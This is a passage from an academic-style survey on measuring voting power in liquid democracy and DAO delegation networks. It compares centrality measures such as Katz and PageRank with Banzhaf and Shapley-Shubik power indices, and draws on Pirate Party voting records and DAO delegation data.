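A member can name several delegates by ranking them or by dividing the vote among them, for example by giving 60% to one person and 40% to another. In a DAO, votes are also unequal because members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. To represent split votes and unequal stakes, a delegation graph needs a stake for each voter and a share for each arrow.

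### Stakes on the voters

Network scores can include stakes with one small change. Katz centrality starts everyone with one vote, so the list of ones in its formula becomes the list of stakes, **s**:

$$\mathbf{k} = (I - \alpha A)^{-1}\mathbf{s}$$

With one delegate per voter and no cycles, the result is still an expected voting weight. A vote from *d* steps away arrives with probability *p*ᵈ as before, but it now counts for the sender's whole stake.

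Counting tokens instead of people can reverse the ranking of two delegates. Suppose each delegate holds one token. The first has two direct delegators with one token each, and the second has one direct delegator with five tokens. At α = 0.5, the first delegate leads by 2 to 1.5 if the score counts people, and the second leads by 3.5 to 2 if it counts tokens.

Unequal stakes also raise the limit on how much voting weight a long chain can deliver on average. If each voter is equally likely to delegate or not, the limit is two votes when stakes are equal and twice the largest stake in the chain when they are not. Someone with a million tokens who is four steps away still delivers 62,500 tokens on average.

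The delegative game already lets voters start with different weights.

### Copying a vote or dividing it

When a voter has two delegates, Katz centrality copies the vote and PageRank divides it. Suppose X names both Y and Z as delegates, and Y and Z each name W. With α = 0.9, the scores are:

| Voter | Katz centrality | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y and Z | 1.9 each | 1.45 each |
| W | 4.42 | 3.61 |

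W's Katz score is higher than the number of people in the network. Both copies of X's vote reach W and together add 1.62 to the score. Under PageRank the vote adds 0.81, the same as if X had reached W through one intermediary. If everyone names two delegates, the number of copies doubles at every step, and the Katz scores are infinite unless α is below one half.

Katz centrality therefore can't be used to count votes when people may name several delegates, but it still makes sense as a count of endorsements. For example, a platform looking for moderators whom many members trust has no reason to give less weight to a member's trust in one person because that member also trusts another.

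*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) suggests a rule between the two. The computer scientist Bryan Ford had earlier proposed letting voters split their votes so that no delegate became too powerful, and the paper suggests rewarding voters who do so. The table shows the result of each rule, before any damping, when a voter names four delegates.

| Rule | Each delegate receives | All four receive |
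|---|---|---|
| Full copy (Katz centrality) | 1 | 4 |
| Bonus for spreading, as in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* | 1/2 | 2 |
| Equal split (PageRank) | 1/4 | 1 |

Only the last rule keeps to one person, one vote. The bonus would discourage people from all picking the same celebrity, but they could get around it. If the four delegates all pass their votes to the celebrity, bonus included, the celebrity gets twice the voting weight that a direct delegation would give.

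Even an equal split can weaken accountability. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) studies a system in which voters name several possible delegates and the system picks one, to keep the largest voting weight low. Splitting the votes would take less computation and could lower that maximum but never raise it. The paper still argues for a single delegate, because a split vote can scatter among many people, leaving the voter with no single representative to hold to account. *Pirates in Wonderland* (2021) also distinguishes splitting a vote from assigning it to one of several named delegates.

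*Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (2023) has voters rank their delegates and computes the split from everyone's rankings, so voters need not choose the shares themselves. It also suggests that voters could set the shares among delegates they rank equally.

### Votes that come back

A split vote can return to its owner without being trapped, because part of it leaves the loop each time around. Degrave (2014), in *Resolving multi-proxy transitive vote delegation*, divides each absent voter's vote equally among the delegates through whom it can reach a ballot. In part of his example, O delegates to P, P splits between Q and R, and Q splits between O and S. Only R and S vote.

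O's score in this system is 2.333. Degrave warns that O would cast fewer votes than this if they voted, because O's own delegation to P would then lapse. O would cast 1.75 votes: their own, half of Q's and a quarter of P's.

PageRank and random walk decay differ in the same way in a cycle. A quarter of whatever reaches O comes back after one lap, a sixteenth after two, and so on, so the score counts each vote 4/3 times. Dividing 2.333 by 4/3 gives 1.75. Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues (2025), in *Propagational Proxy Voting*, use this division to define a measure of influence called the net proxy vote. Their voters can split a vote among proposals as well as people, and they tried the system with 69 students on a budget question.

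### Keeping part of the vote

Bersetche (2022), in *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation*, also lets voters keep a share of their vote and cast it themselves. His measure has four steps:

1. Each voter divides their vote into shares that add up to one. The matrix *P* has a column for each voter, and *P*ᵢᵢ is the share that voter *i* keeps.
2. Remove the kept shares from *P*. The remaining matrix, *P̃*, contains only the shares that people pass on.
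3. Find how many votes arrive at each voter, including their own and any that return. These totals satisfy **u** = **1** + *P̃***u**, so **u** = (*I* − *P̃*)⁻¹**1**.
4. Multiply each total by the share that the voter keeps. The voting weight is *Vᵢ* = *P*ᵢᵢ*uᵢ*.

Suppose voter 1 keeps half and gives half to voter 2. Voter 2 gives half to voter 1 and half to voter 3, and voter 3 keeps everything. Then

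$$u_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 u_2, \qquad u_2 = 1 + \tfrac12 u_1, \qquad u_3 = 1 + \tfrac12 u_2$$

and all three totals are 2. Voter 1 keeps half of 2 and casts one vote, voter 2 casts none, and voter 3 casts two. The sum is three, the number of voters.

The votes cast always add up to the number of voters if every vote can reach somebody who keeps a share. Summing the equations for **u** shows that the total arriving equals one vote per person plus everything that people pass on. Subtracting what they pass on from both sides leaves the votes cast on the left and the number of voters on the right.

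Voter 1 casts more than half of their own vote because a quarter of it returns from voter 2 and is divided the same way again. In the end, voter 1 casts two thirds of it and voter 3 casts one third. Voter 1 also casts one third of voter 2's vote, and voter 3 casts the other two thirds.

Bersetche shows that a PageRank-type score miscounts votes when it treats a kept share as an arrow from a voter to themselves. In one of his examples with three voters, only voter 1 keeps any share, so voter 1 should cast all three votes. The score gives voter 1 only 3/5 of a vote because it continues to move votes that voter 1 has already cast.

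Bersetche's measure can also start with each voter's stake instead of a weight of 1 per voter. If the three voters hold 60, 30 and 10 tokens, voter 1 casts 40 + 10 = 50 tokens and voter 3 casts 20 + 20 + 10 = 50.

### A small leak

The equations have no solution when a group of people pass everything to each other, as in the four-voter cycle, because the votes never stop moving. Bersetche therefore adds an imaginary participant who takes a small fraction ε of every vote at each step, including when someone casts it. In the cycle, each voter's total is then 1/ε. The imaginary participant receives ε × 4/ε = 4 votes, so all four votes are lost however small ε is.

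The leak also reduces votes that aren't in a cycle. With ε = 0.1, the three voters above cast 0.82, 0 and 1.64 votes, and the extra participant receives the remaining 0.55. Votes passed along long chains lose the most, as they do in viscous democracy. Someone who keeps their whole vote has a weight of (1 − ε) times their PageRank at α = 1 − ε. Bersetche's basic measure is the limit as ε shrinks to zero, and it loses only the votes in inescapable cycles.

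He keeps a positive leak because it guarantees an equilibrium, a set of delegations that nobody would want to change alone. In his model, voters care only about who casts their own vote. One example has two voters:

- Voter 1 would most like their vote to be lost, would next like to cast it, and would least like voter 2 to cast it.
- Voter 2 would most like voter 1 to cast their vote, would next like to cast it, and would least like it to be lost.

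Without a leak, the two voters never settle on how much to delegate. If voter 2 delegates everything to voter 1, voter 1 delegates everything back, and both votes are lost. Voter 2 responds by keeping a share. Even 1% is enough for voter 2 to end up casting both votes in full, because voter 1 keeps returning the rest. Voter 1 then stops delegating, and voter 2 goes back to delegating everything.

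The problem is the sudden jump between keeping nothing and keeping 1%. With a leak of 10%, a voter 2 who kept 1% would cast only about 4.5% of their own vote, because most of it would leak away as it circulates. With the leak, small changes in a share have small effects, and Bersetche proves that an equilibrium exists for any leak between 0 and 1.

Much of the vote can still be lost at an equilibrium. With a 10% leak, this example has an equilibrium in which each voter keeps about 19% and passes on the rest, and about 37% of each vote is lost. A smaller leak hardly helps, because the voters keep less and their votes circulate for longer, and the loss approaches one third. The example is extreme, since voter 1 wants to lose the vote, but it shows that a tiny leak per step doesn't guarantee a tiny loss overall. Bersetche's proof also leaves open whether real voters would find the equilibrium.

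### Why a fraction is not a probability

Giving half a vote to each of two people can lead to different totals from tossing a coin to choose between them, as another of Bersetche's examples shows. In it, voters 1 and 4 keep their votes. Voter 2 gives 1/2 to voter 1, 1/4 to voter 3 and 1/4 to voter 4, and voter 3 passes everything to voter 2.

| How to read voter 2's shares | Votes for voter 1 | Votes for voter 4 | Votes lost |
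|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of one vote | 7/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Probabilities of choosing one delegate | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

If the shares are probabilities, voter 2 picks voter 3 a quarter of the time. The two then form a cycle and lose two votes, so the average loss is half a vote. If the shares are fractions, the quarter that goes to voter 3 returns to voter 2 and divides again, until all of it has reached voter 1 or voter 4.

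PageRank's random walker matches fractional delegation because it chooses again each time it visits a voter, whereas a voter who delegates by probabilities picks one delegate for the whole ballot. With fractions, voter 3 gets the same result by delegating to voter 2 as by copying voter 2's split between voters 1 and 4, but with probabilities, copying gives a better result because it can't create a cycle.

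Treating the shares of a split delegation as fractions of a vote or as probabilities can also give delegates different power, even when their average votes are the same. Suppose X gives Y 60% and Z 40%, and a proposal needs more than half of the three votes. Y and Z average 1.6 and 1.4 votes either way. If the shares are fractions, Y always has a majority, so Y's Banzhaf measure is 1 and Z's is 0. If they are probabilities, whoever X picks has two votes and decides alone, so the measures average 0.6 for Y and 0.4 for Z.

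### Power indices for split votes

After Bersetche's measure turns the shares into voting weights, the people who keep a share can be treated as players in an ordinary weighted voting game. In the example with 60, 30 and 10 tokens, voters 1 and 3 end up with 50 each, so neither can alone pass a proposal that needs more than 50. By delegating, voter 1 gave up the power to decide every proposal alone, and voter 3 gained a veto despite holding only 10 tokens.

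This calculation leaves out voter 2, who passes everything on, just as the endpoint game leaves out delegators. Zhang and Grossi's path condition can be adapted to split votes by counting only the part of each vote that reaches a ballot without leaving the group. Voters 1 and 2 then have 50 tokens together, voters 1 and 3 have 40, and voters 2 and 3 have 25, so only all three together can win.

| Voter | Stake | Tokens cast | Banzhaf measure, final weights | Banzhaf measure, path condition |
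|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

As with undivided votes, the path condition is the better choice if voter 2 might withdraw.

### A Banzhaf index for paths

Some researchers have tried to combine both traditions in a single measure. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Measuring Degree of Centrality in Social Networks* (Grofman and Owen, 1982) applies Banzhaf's idea to communication. It treats a path that connects one person to another as a winning coalition, and a person has a swing if the remaining members can't make the connection without them. A person's centrality is their share of all the swings.

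In a 13-person organisation with one boss, three managers and nine workers, the boss has 12 swings, each manager 7 and each worker 2. If there are instead two managers and ten workers, the boss still has 12 swings but each manager has 11, because the boss can reach the workers only through a manager.

The four-voter networks show what this measures in a delegation graph. The chain contains six paths, and the star contains three.

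| Voter | Swings in the chain | Share | Swings in the star | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3/16 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5/16 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5/16 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3/16 | 3 | 1/2 |

In the chain, voter 1, to whom nobody delegates, ties with voter 4, who can receive every vote, because sending a vote earns as much credit as receiving one. The measure is useful for finding the intermediaries on whom the flow of votes depends, but it doesn't rank voters by how many votes they can cast. It also has no quota, since "winning" only means making a connection.

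### Shapley-Shubik indices as arrow weights

Hu and Shapley (2003) connect the traditions more closely in *On authority distributions in organizations*. In their model, each member of an organisation has a "command game", which specifies the groups that can determine that member's choice on a given kind of issue. For example, an employer may command an employee at work but not in a presidential election.

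The Shapley-Shubik index of each command game gives the weights on the arrows from that member to the people who influence them. Authority then passes along these arrows. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is *j*'s index in *i*'s command game, the authority distribution π satisfies

$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i\,P(i,j)$$

so a person has authority by having power over people with authority. This is PageRank's rule without damping, and power indices replace the equal split.

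Suppose a majority of A, B and C determines A's choice, B needs A's approval, and C does whatever A wants. The indices are as follows.

| Whose choice | A's index | B's index | C's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B's | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C's | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The solution gives A an authority of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. C obeys A completely but still has some authority, because C has a say in what A does.

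If every member has the same command game, all the rows are the same and the authority distribution is that game's Shapley-Shubik index, so the index is a special case of a network measure. In *Authority Measure for Opinion Dynamics*, Milchtaich, Peretz and Tsodikovich (2024) consider a network in which people adopt the majority opinion among their neighbours. Hu and Shapley's method then ranks people by their number of neighbours, one of the simplest centrality measures. They also show that the method is the only one that satisfies three conditions, and they construct a Banzhaf version.

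The method works poorly on an ordinary delegation graph. A delegator's command game gives all the power to the delegate, so all authority ends up with the endpoint, which is voter 4 in both the chain and the star. The eight-voter network has two endpoints, A and B, and any division of authority between them satisfies the equation. The main purpose of a ranking is to compare A and B, who vote in the same ballot, but Milchtaich and colleagues see no meaningful way to compare people in such separate groups.

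Peters, Timmer and van den Brink (2016), in *Power on Digraphs*, avoid this problem by scoring control relationships directly and counting indirect control in full. One family of their measures scores people by how many others they control minus how many control them. If a delegate controls their delegators, voter 4 scores 3 in both the chain and the star. In a second family, the people who control someone share the credit, so voter 4 scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, in the chain and 3 in the star. Neither family has a quota for the final vote.

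Studies of company ownership have gone furthest in combining thresholds with flows. Abeltino and colleagues describe the Network Power Index, which is estimated by simulation. Each round puts the shareholders in a random order, as the Shapley-Shubik index does, and gives control to the one who is pivotal for a threshold such as 50%. Control then passes along chains of ownership with a damping factor, and the index is the average over many rounds. A later version, Network Power Flow, also credits intermediaries.

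This suits companies because each one has its own shareholders and its own majority to win. Liquid democracy usually has one final ballot, and a person with a single delegate has no rival holders for a random order to select from. Someone who splits a vote is a closer match, but in the 60/40 example the delegate who receives 60% of the vote controls only that share, whereas a majority shareholder controls the whole company.

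## What voting records and simulations show

Small invented networks can show where the measures disagree, but only real voting records can show which measure fits a working platform. Kling and colleagues studied the LiquidFeedback installation of Germany's Pirate Party from 13 August 2010 to 25 November 2013. In 2026 Grossi and colleagues still cited that study as the empirical analysis of power in liquid democracy, and they did not add their own test on voting records.

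The records cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, or about 77 votes per proposal. Votes on the platform were public, so Kling and colleagues could reconstruct how many votes each person carried on each proposal and which way they cast them.

Most voters carried only their own vote, and only 38 people ever had more than 100 delegations. The number of delegations people received became more unequal over time. Mutual delegations became rarer as small groups who trusted each other gave way to ordinary voters delegating to a few hubs. After the party's 2011 congress, members argued over whether super-voters made the system undemocratic, and many users became inactive.

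### Power that members had and power that they used

Kling and colleagues measured each voter's power on each proposal in two ways. Potential power means that the voter could have decided the result. Let *T* be all the votes cast on a proposal, *O* the yes votes from everyone except voter *i*, *wᵢ* the votes that *i* casts, and *q* the quota as a share of the votes cast. Voter *i* has potential power when

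$$0 < qT - O < w_i$$

so the proposal is short of the quota without *i*'s yes, but by less than the votes *i* holds. This is the swing voter of the Banzhaf measure, applied to one actual vote instead of to all possible groups.

A voter exercised power if their ballot reversed the result. Kling and colleagues tested for this by removing the ballot and checking whether the outcome changed. Proposals on the platform usually need two thirds of the votes to pass.

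| Everyone else's votes | Result without the delegate | If the delegate votes yes | If the delegate votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 yes, 55 no | 45%, fails | 58%, fails | 35%, fails |
| 60 yes, 40 no | 60%, fails | 69%, passes | 46%, fails |
| 70 yes, 30 no | 70%, passes | 77%, passes | 54%, fails |

The delegate has potential power in the last two rows. In the row with 60 yes votes, the delegate exercises it only by voting yes, and in the row with 70, only by voting no. A delegate who votes for the outcome the others would have reached anyway exercises no power by this definition.

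Potential power grew roughly in line with the number of votes a person carried, but exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, powerful voters reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided.

Delegations also changed fewer results than the argument about super-voters might suggest. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the counts, 84.9% of results stayed the same, though the remaining 15% is still a substantial share of a party's decisions. The calculation assumes that no delegator would otherwise have voted. If some would have voted, and differently from their delegate, the true effect of delegation could be larger or smaller.

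### How well the indices predicted potential power

Kling and colleagues then asked whether power indices could have predicted who had potential power. They treated each proposal as a weighted voting game among the people who voted, weighting each voter by the votes they carried, and estimated the indices with a million simulated votes per proposal.

Both classical indices were too low and rose too slowly as weight increased. Kling and colleagues attributed this to the assumption that a voter is as likely to oppose a proposal as to support it. Pirate Party members approved about 71% of the proposals they voted on, partly because a proposal needed a minimum number of supporters to reach a vote. Kling and colleagues designed three new indices to account for this bias and compared all five.

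| Index | How voters come to approve a proposal | Squared error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | Each voter has a separate chance, with all values equally likely | 1.320 | 297.9 |
| Shapley-Shubik | All voters share one chance, with all values equally likely | 0.903 | 78.6 |
| Beta | Separate chances, tilted towards approval | 2.220 | 227.8 |
| Regression | Separate chances, higher for voters with more delegations | 2.266 | 232.0 |
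| Beta2 | One shared chance, tilted towards approval | 0.627 | 76.6 |

The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between average predicted power and average potential power at each weight from 1 to 100. If every weight counts once, the typical error is about 11 percentage points for the Banzhaf measure, 10 for the Shapley-Shubik index and 8 for beta2. Perplexity measures the quality of the predictions for each voter in each vote, and lower values are better.

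Beta2 is the Shapley-Shubik index with one change. In Straffin's model of that index, every value of the shared chance *p* is equally likely. Beta2 draws *p* from a curve fitted to the members' approval rates:

$$\beta2_i = \int_0^1 D_i(p)\, f(p)\, dp, \qquad f(p) \approx 4.02\, p^2 (1-p)^{0.17}$$

Here *Dᵢ*(*p*) is the probability that voter *i* is decisive when everyone else votes yes with probability *p*. The curve *f* averages 0.72 and gives little weight to proposals that almost everyone dislikes. Setting *f*(*p*) = 1 gives the Shapley-Shubik index.

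In the example with 5, 4 and 1 votes and a quota of six, beta2 gives A about 0.88 and B and C about 0.16 each. The Shapley-Shubik index gives A 0.67 and B and C 0.17 each. A scores higher on beta2 because A holds a veto, which matters more when the other voters usually approve.

Beta2 has only a modest advantage over the Shapley-Shubik index, especially in perplexity, and Kling and colleagues fitted its curve to the same voting history on which they tested it. Overfitting is probably slight because they fitted only two numbers, but nobody has shown that the curve would fit another platform. The gap between assuming separate chances and assuming shared ones is much larger, at least in perplexity, and it doesn't depend on the fitted curve, because it already appears with the Shapley-Shubik index.

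### Why a shared opinion fits better

The reason is how much support varies from one proposal to the next. The table gives the approximate probability that a delegate facing a great many small voters is decisive when a proposal needs two thirds of the votes.

| Delegate's share of the votes | Separate chances averaging 50% (Banzhaf) | Separate chances averaging 72% (beta) | One shared chance, all values equally likely (Shapley-Shubik) | One shared chance, tilted towards approval (beta2) |
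|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.172 |

If small voters decide independently, about the same proportion of them supports every proposal. When that proportion is 50%, a delegate with 10% of the votes can lift a proposal from 45% to 55%, which is always short of the required supermajority. When it is 72%, the same delegate can lift every proposal from 65% to 75% and so decides every outcome, while a delegate with 5% has no effect because proposals pass without them. The Banzhaf measure is therefore too low here, and the beta index jumps from too low to far too high.

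If voters share an opinion about each proposal, support varies widely between proposals. The delegate is decisive when support falls in a band just below the quota, and this band widens almost in proportion to the delegate's share, which accounts for the near-linear growth in the Pirate Party's records. Near two thirds, the curve for beta2 is about one and a half times as high as the flat line of the Shapley-Shubik index, which explains why that index came out too low.

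Real proposals on the platform drew far fewer voters than assumed in the table, so the contrasts were smaller. The Banzhaf measure still did badly. This matters for the indices designed for delegation because Zhang and Grossi's delegative Banzhaf measure and the measure of Colley and colleagues both assume that voters form opinions independently and with even odds, the two assumptions that fitted worst. Those models would forecast power in a party with shared values better if they included a shared opinion. The Pirates' votes matter less to someone judging the rules alone, as Felsenthal and Machover do.

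### What near-linear growth means for each approach

If power grows almost linearly with the number of votes a person carries, each additional vote adds about the same chance of deciding the result. A count of votes then gives nearly the same ranking as a power index and takes almost no computation.

A straight-line relationship between votes and the chance of deciding also removes an objection to expected voting weight. In a small assembly, putting average votes into a power index gives wrong answers, because a vote that takes someone past the quota adds more power than the others. When the relationship is a straight line, averaging the votes first gives the same result as averaging the power. Suppose a delegate carries 10 votes on half of all issues and 20 on the rest, and each vote adds half a percentage point to the chance of deciding. The delegate is then decisive 5% of the time on the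 first kind of issue and 10% on the second. The average is 7.5%, the same as for an average weight of 15 votes.

However, Kling and colleagues did not test any centrality measure. They measured weight as the number of votes a person cast on a proposal after all suspensions had taken effect, which is unknown until the vote closes. Expected voting weight is a forecast of that number. The study supports inferring power from weight, but not inferring weight from a person's position in the delegation graph.

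The records also suggest that the forecast would be poor if it gave every member the same chance of voting. The median user had voted 8 times, while 54 people had voted more than 1,000 times. The median was 64 votes among people who had received delegations and 42 among those who had ever delegated. People at the centre of the network were thus much more likely to vote than those at its edge.

A voting theorist can draw support from the same study, since potential power is defined by a quota and the best predictor was a power index. Holding 20 votes also means something different when 50 people vote than when 500 do, and an index accounts for this without further adjustment. But the games in the study included only casting voters as players, so the results don't show whether delegators should receive a score.

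### Delegates who hold back

On average, delegates exercised a third of their potential power, which raises an objection to both power indices and network centrality. Both measure what a person could do, not what they will do. Two delegates with the same score may behave quite differently, so ranking them as equally influential would mislead members.

Kling and colleagues found that people with many delegations agreed with the majority of the other voters more often than ordinary members did, and approved more proposals. In a regression, the estimated chance of approving a proposal was 69% for someone with one vote and 76% for someone with 100. These users had not approved proposals unusually often before they collected many delegations, so the change seems to have followed the delegations. Kling and colleagues suggest that social pressure was the cause, since everyone could see when one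 person's vote had defeated a proposal.

This behaviour affected the whole platform. Members grew more critical with experience, and their approval rate fell from about 80% on their first votes to below 50% on later ones. At that rate, hardly any proposal would have reached two-thirds approval. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates cast for others, the approval rate settled at about 70%.

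Before a delegation began, the delegate and follower had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two users picked at random. Delegates were therefore not simply repeating their followers' views, and they had a good deal of freedom, which makes their restraint more notable.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this restraint. The figures for the heaviest voters come from a few dozen people in one party. A delegate who argued for a proposal before the vote may have helped create the majority they then voted with, and exercised power would not measure that influence. Small effects also add up, since delegations together changed 15% of results. Kling and colleagues chose to predict potential power because they were worried about abuse and saw no reason to assume the restraint would last.

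So the objection is strong against reading a score as a forecast of who will get their way, but much weaker against using it to warn members where power could be misused. A platform could publish the score alongside exercised power, which is easy to compute once a vote has closed.

### Simulated networks

Colley and colleagues simulated votes on several types of network, each with 100 voters and links showing who was allowed to delegate to whom. On average, ten others were allowed to delegate to each voter. For each type, they generated five networks and sampled 5,000 combinations of votes and delegations on each network. They then estimated how often each voter could have changed the result by voting directly.

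Voters' scores correlated strongly with in-degree, the number of people allowed to delegate to a voter directly. Power was most unequal on preferential-attachment networks, which grow by linking each newcomer to people who already have many links. Scores there ranged from 0.063 to 0.35. On small-world networks, where most links join neighbours and nobody collects very many, they ranged only from 0.094 to 0.159. If all 100 people voted directly, each would score about 0.08.

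In-degree is the simplest centrality measure, so this is the closest thing to evidence that power indices and centrality measures agree on larger networks. Part of the agreement comes from the design, because simulated delegators pick at random among their permitted delegates, so a voter with more possible delegators receives more votes on average. Real delegators tend to choose the same few delegates.

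In-degree fails to track power in one type of network. Colley and colleagues arranged the voters in ten layers of ten, and everyone could delegate to anyone in the next layer. Voters in all layers but the first have an in-degree of ten, yet power rose from layer to layer, quickly at first and then slowly. PageRank and random walk decay reproduce this pattern because they follow votes along the whole path, not just direct links. With α = 0.5, a voter in the first layer scores 1, in the second 1.5, and in the third 1.75, and the scores level off just below 2.

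With fixed lists of proxies, the gap between proxies and other voters was smaller with 50 proxies among 100 voters than with 20. When there were only a few proxies, each was almost certain to be able to change the result.

Armstrong and colleagues simulated viscous democracy, which reduces the value of a vote each time someone passes it on. In their simulations, this damping kept super-voters from building up large weights and left more voters able to affect the result. In one example of this effect, A is at the end of a chain of four delegators, while B and C have one direct delegator each.

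| Damping factor | A's weight | B's and C's weights | Who can win a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 each | A alone |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 1.8 each | Any two of the three |

The switch happens at about 0.848. Above that value, A has a Banzhaf measure of 1 and the others have 0, while below it all three have 1/2. If A is right 90% of the time and B and C 80%, going below 0.848 also raises the group's accuracy from 90% to 92.8%, because B and C can outvote A when A is wrong.

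Damping didn't always improve accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues ran 300 trials for each setting on random networks of 100 voters and repeated the exercise on seven real networks, including friendships in a karate club and among dolphins. When the average voter was right more than half the time, the most accurate results usually came with a damping factor below 0.5. When the average voter was usually wrong, no damping worked best, since a larger group of such voters does worse than one person.

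These results show that weighting ballots by Katz scores spreads out voting power, as measured by a power index. They don't test how well Katz scores measure influence when every vote counts in full.

### Delegation in DAOs

Blockchain records provide much larger delegation networks than the Pirate Party's, although tokens are very unequally distributed. *Fairness in Token Delegation* reconstructs the networks of five DAOs up to June 2025.

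| DAO | Delegations | Share that holders made to themselves | Most delegations to one address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 6,259 | 77% | 357 |
| Compound | 15,052 | 83% | 344 |
| ENS | 114,467 | 29% | 6,614 |
| Nouns | 964 | 64% | 18 |
| Uniswap | 49,635 | 92% | 454 |

Many holders delegate to themselves because some systems require them to delegate before they can vote. The other delegations form thousands of separate stars, in each of which holders delegate directly to the same delegate. Distance and cycles therefore hardly matter, and PageRank, Katz centrality and random walk decay all rank delegates by what they receive directly.

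Whether a measure counts accounts or tokens matters far more. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. In Uniswap, it is 0.08 for the number of delegators per delegate, which is almost perfectly equal, but 0.99 for delegated voting power. An unweighted network score would therefore make influence in Uniswap look evenly spread, while a score weighted by tokens would make it look highly concentrated.

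In 2026 figures from Madhwal and colleagues, the two largest delegates in the median DAO held more than half of the delegated power, and the five largest held 89%. The largest delegate's share ranged from under 5% to 100% across DAOs. Theorems showing that voting power is approximately proportional to weight assume that no voter dominates, so they don't apply to most of these DAOs, where the quota can matter a great deal.

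A large delegate may also speak for only one holder. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) separates delegates who get more than half of their tokens from a single holder from those with a broader following. In many of the DAOs it covers, the single-holder group has almost all the voting power. The endpoint game would assign power to such a delegate and none to the holder, even though the holder could withdraw most of the delegate's weight. The delegative game's extra detail is useful here.

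Records of votes cast show a similar pattern. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) reports that the leading voter in Uniswap cast an average of 46% of the votes over 48 voting events, though concentration declined slowly during the period. Such votes can involve large sums. In 2021, Uniswap's voters gave $20 million to a new lobbying group (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, 2022).

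Many delegates, however, do not vote at all. In the median DAO studied by Madhwal and colleagues, the number of addresses voting on a typical recent proposal was only 3.2% of the number of registered delegates. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* cites a finding that delegates in eighteen DAOs voted on about a third of proposals. In the paper's simulations, if the most popular 30% of delegates fail to vote and nobody has named a backup, 26% of ballots go uncounted when people choose delegates without seeing others' choices, and 49% when popularity is visible and strongly attracts more delegations.

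Researchers disagree about whether delegation causes the concentration of voting power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* finds that delegated power is more concentrated than direct voting power in practice, except in the 0x Protocol, where a holder can divide tokens among several delegates. In about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, though, the difference was negligible because few holders delegated.

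*DAO Decentralization* (2023) argues that delegation tends to decentralise. It treats all inactive holders as a single bloc, since they all do the same thing, and proves that moving their tokens to delegates breaks up this bloc as long as no delegate becomes too large. Treating them as a bloc is reasonable if the concern is that nothing can pass because most holders are absent, but less convincing if the concern is who wins, because absent holders don't coordinate and large delegates can.

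### No real delegation network ranked both ways

Nobody appears to have published a study that ranks the members of one real delegation network by both power indices and centrality measures. The nearest studies each lack a part of the comparison:

- Kling and colleagues had the delegations and the votes but computed only power indices.
- *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) applies PageRank to real DAO voters and finds that people who contribute to the projects tend to score higher. Its links join people who voted on the same proposals, however, and don't represent delegations.
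- *A theory on power in networks* (2015) ranks European countries by their position in the natural gas pipeline network, using a Shapley measure, a bargaining measure and centrality scores. The bargaining measure gave the oddest ranking, with Germany level with twelve other countries in 14th place. Pipelines carry no votes and have no quota, so the result can't settle which measure suits an assembly.

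The Pirate Party's records would allow a direct test. For each proposal, a researcher could take the delegations as they stood before voting began and estimate from earlier votes how often each member takes part. The researcher could then rank the members by expected voting weight, by the delegative Banzhaf measure and by a version of Colley and colleagues' measure with a shared opinion, and check which ranking best predicted who had potential power. The test would have to include members who didn't vote, because these measures also score them. Kling and colleagues note that all party members have access to the full dataset.

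## Using the rankings: computation, manipulation and choosing representatives

Rankings based on power indices are hard to compute. The Banzhaf measure counts the groups that a voter can swing, and the number of possible groups doubles with each extra voter. With 30 voters there are about 537 million groups to check per voter, and with 60 there are more than 500 quadrillion.

Such problems belong to a class called #P ("sharp P"), which covers counting the solutions to a problem when any proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody has found a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

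Both power indices are #P-hard to compute in weighted voting games. D'Angelo and colleagues note that the same is true of the delegative game, because an ordinary weighted voting game is a delegative game in which nobody delegates. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021) state in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* that even deciding whether a voter has any power is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as any yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

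### Counting groups by their total

Power indices are hard to compute when weights are large and varied. If weights are small whole numbers, many groups have the same total weight, so an algorithm can count groups by total instead of listing them. D'Angelo and colleagues do this for the delegative game with dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones.

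Line up the voters so that each person's direct and indirect delegators stand immediately before them. Let *tⱼ* be voter *j*'s nominal weight and *wⱼ* the votes that *j* starts with. Let *F*(*j*, *w*) be the number of groups among the first *j* voters that supply *w* votes, assuming that everyone on the path from *j* to the endpoint is present. For the Banzhaf measure,

$$F(j, w) = 2^{\,t_j-1}\,F(j-t_j,\, w) + F(j-1,\, w-w_j)$$

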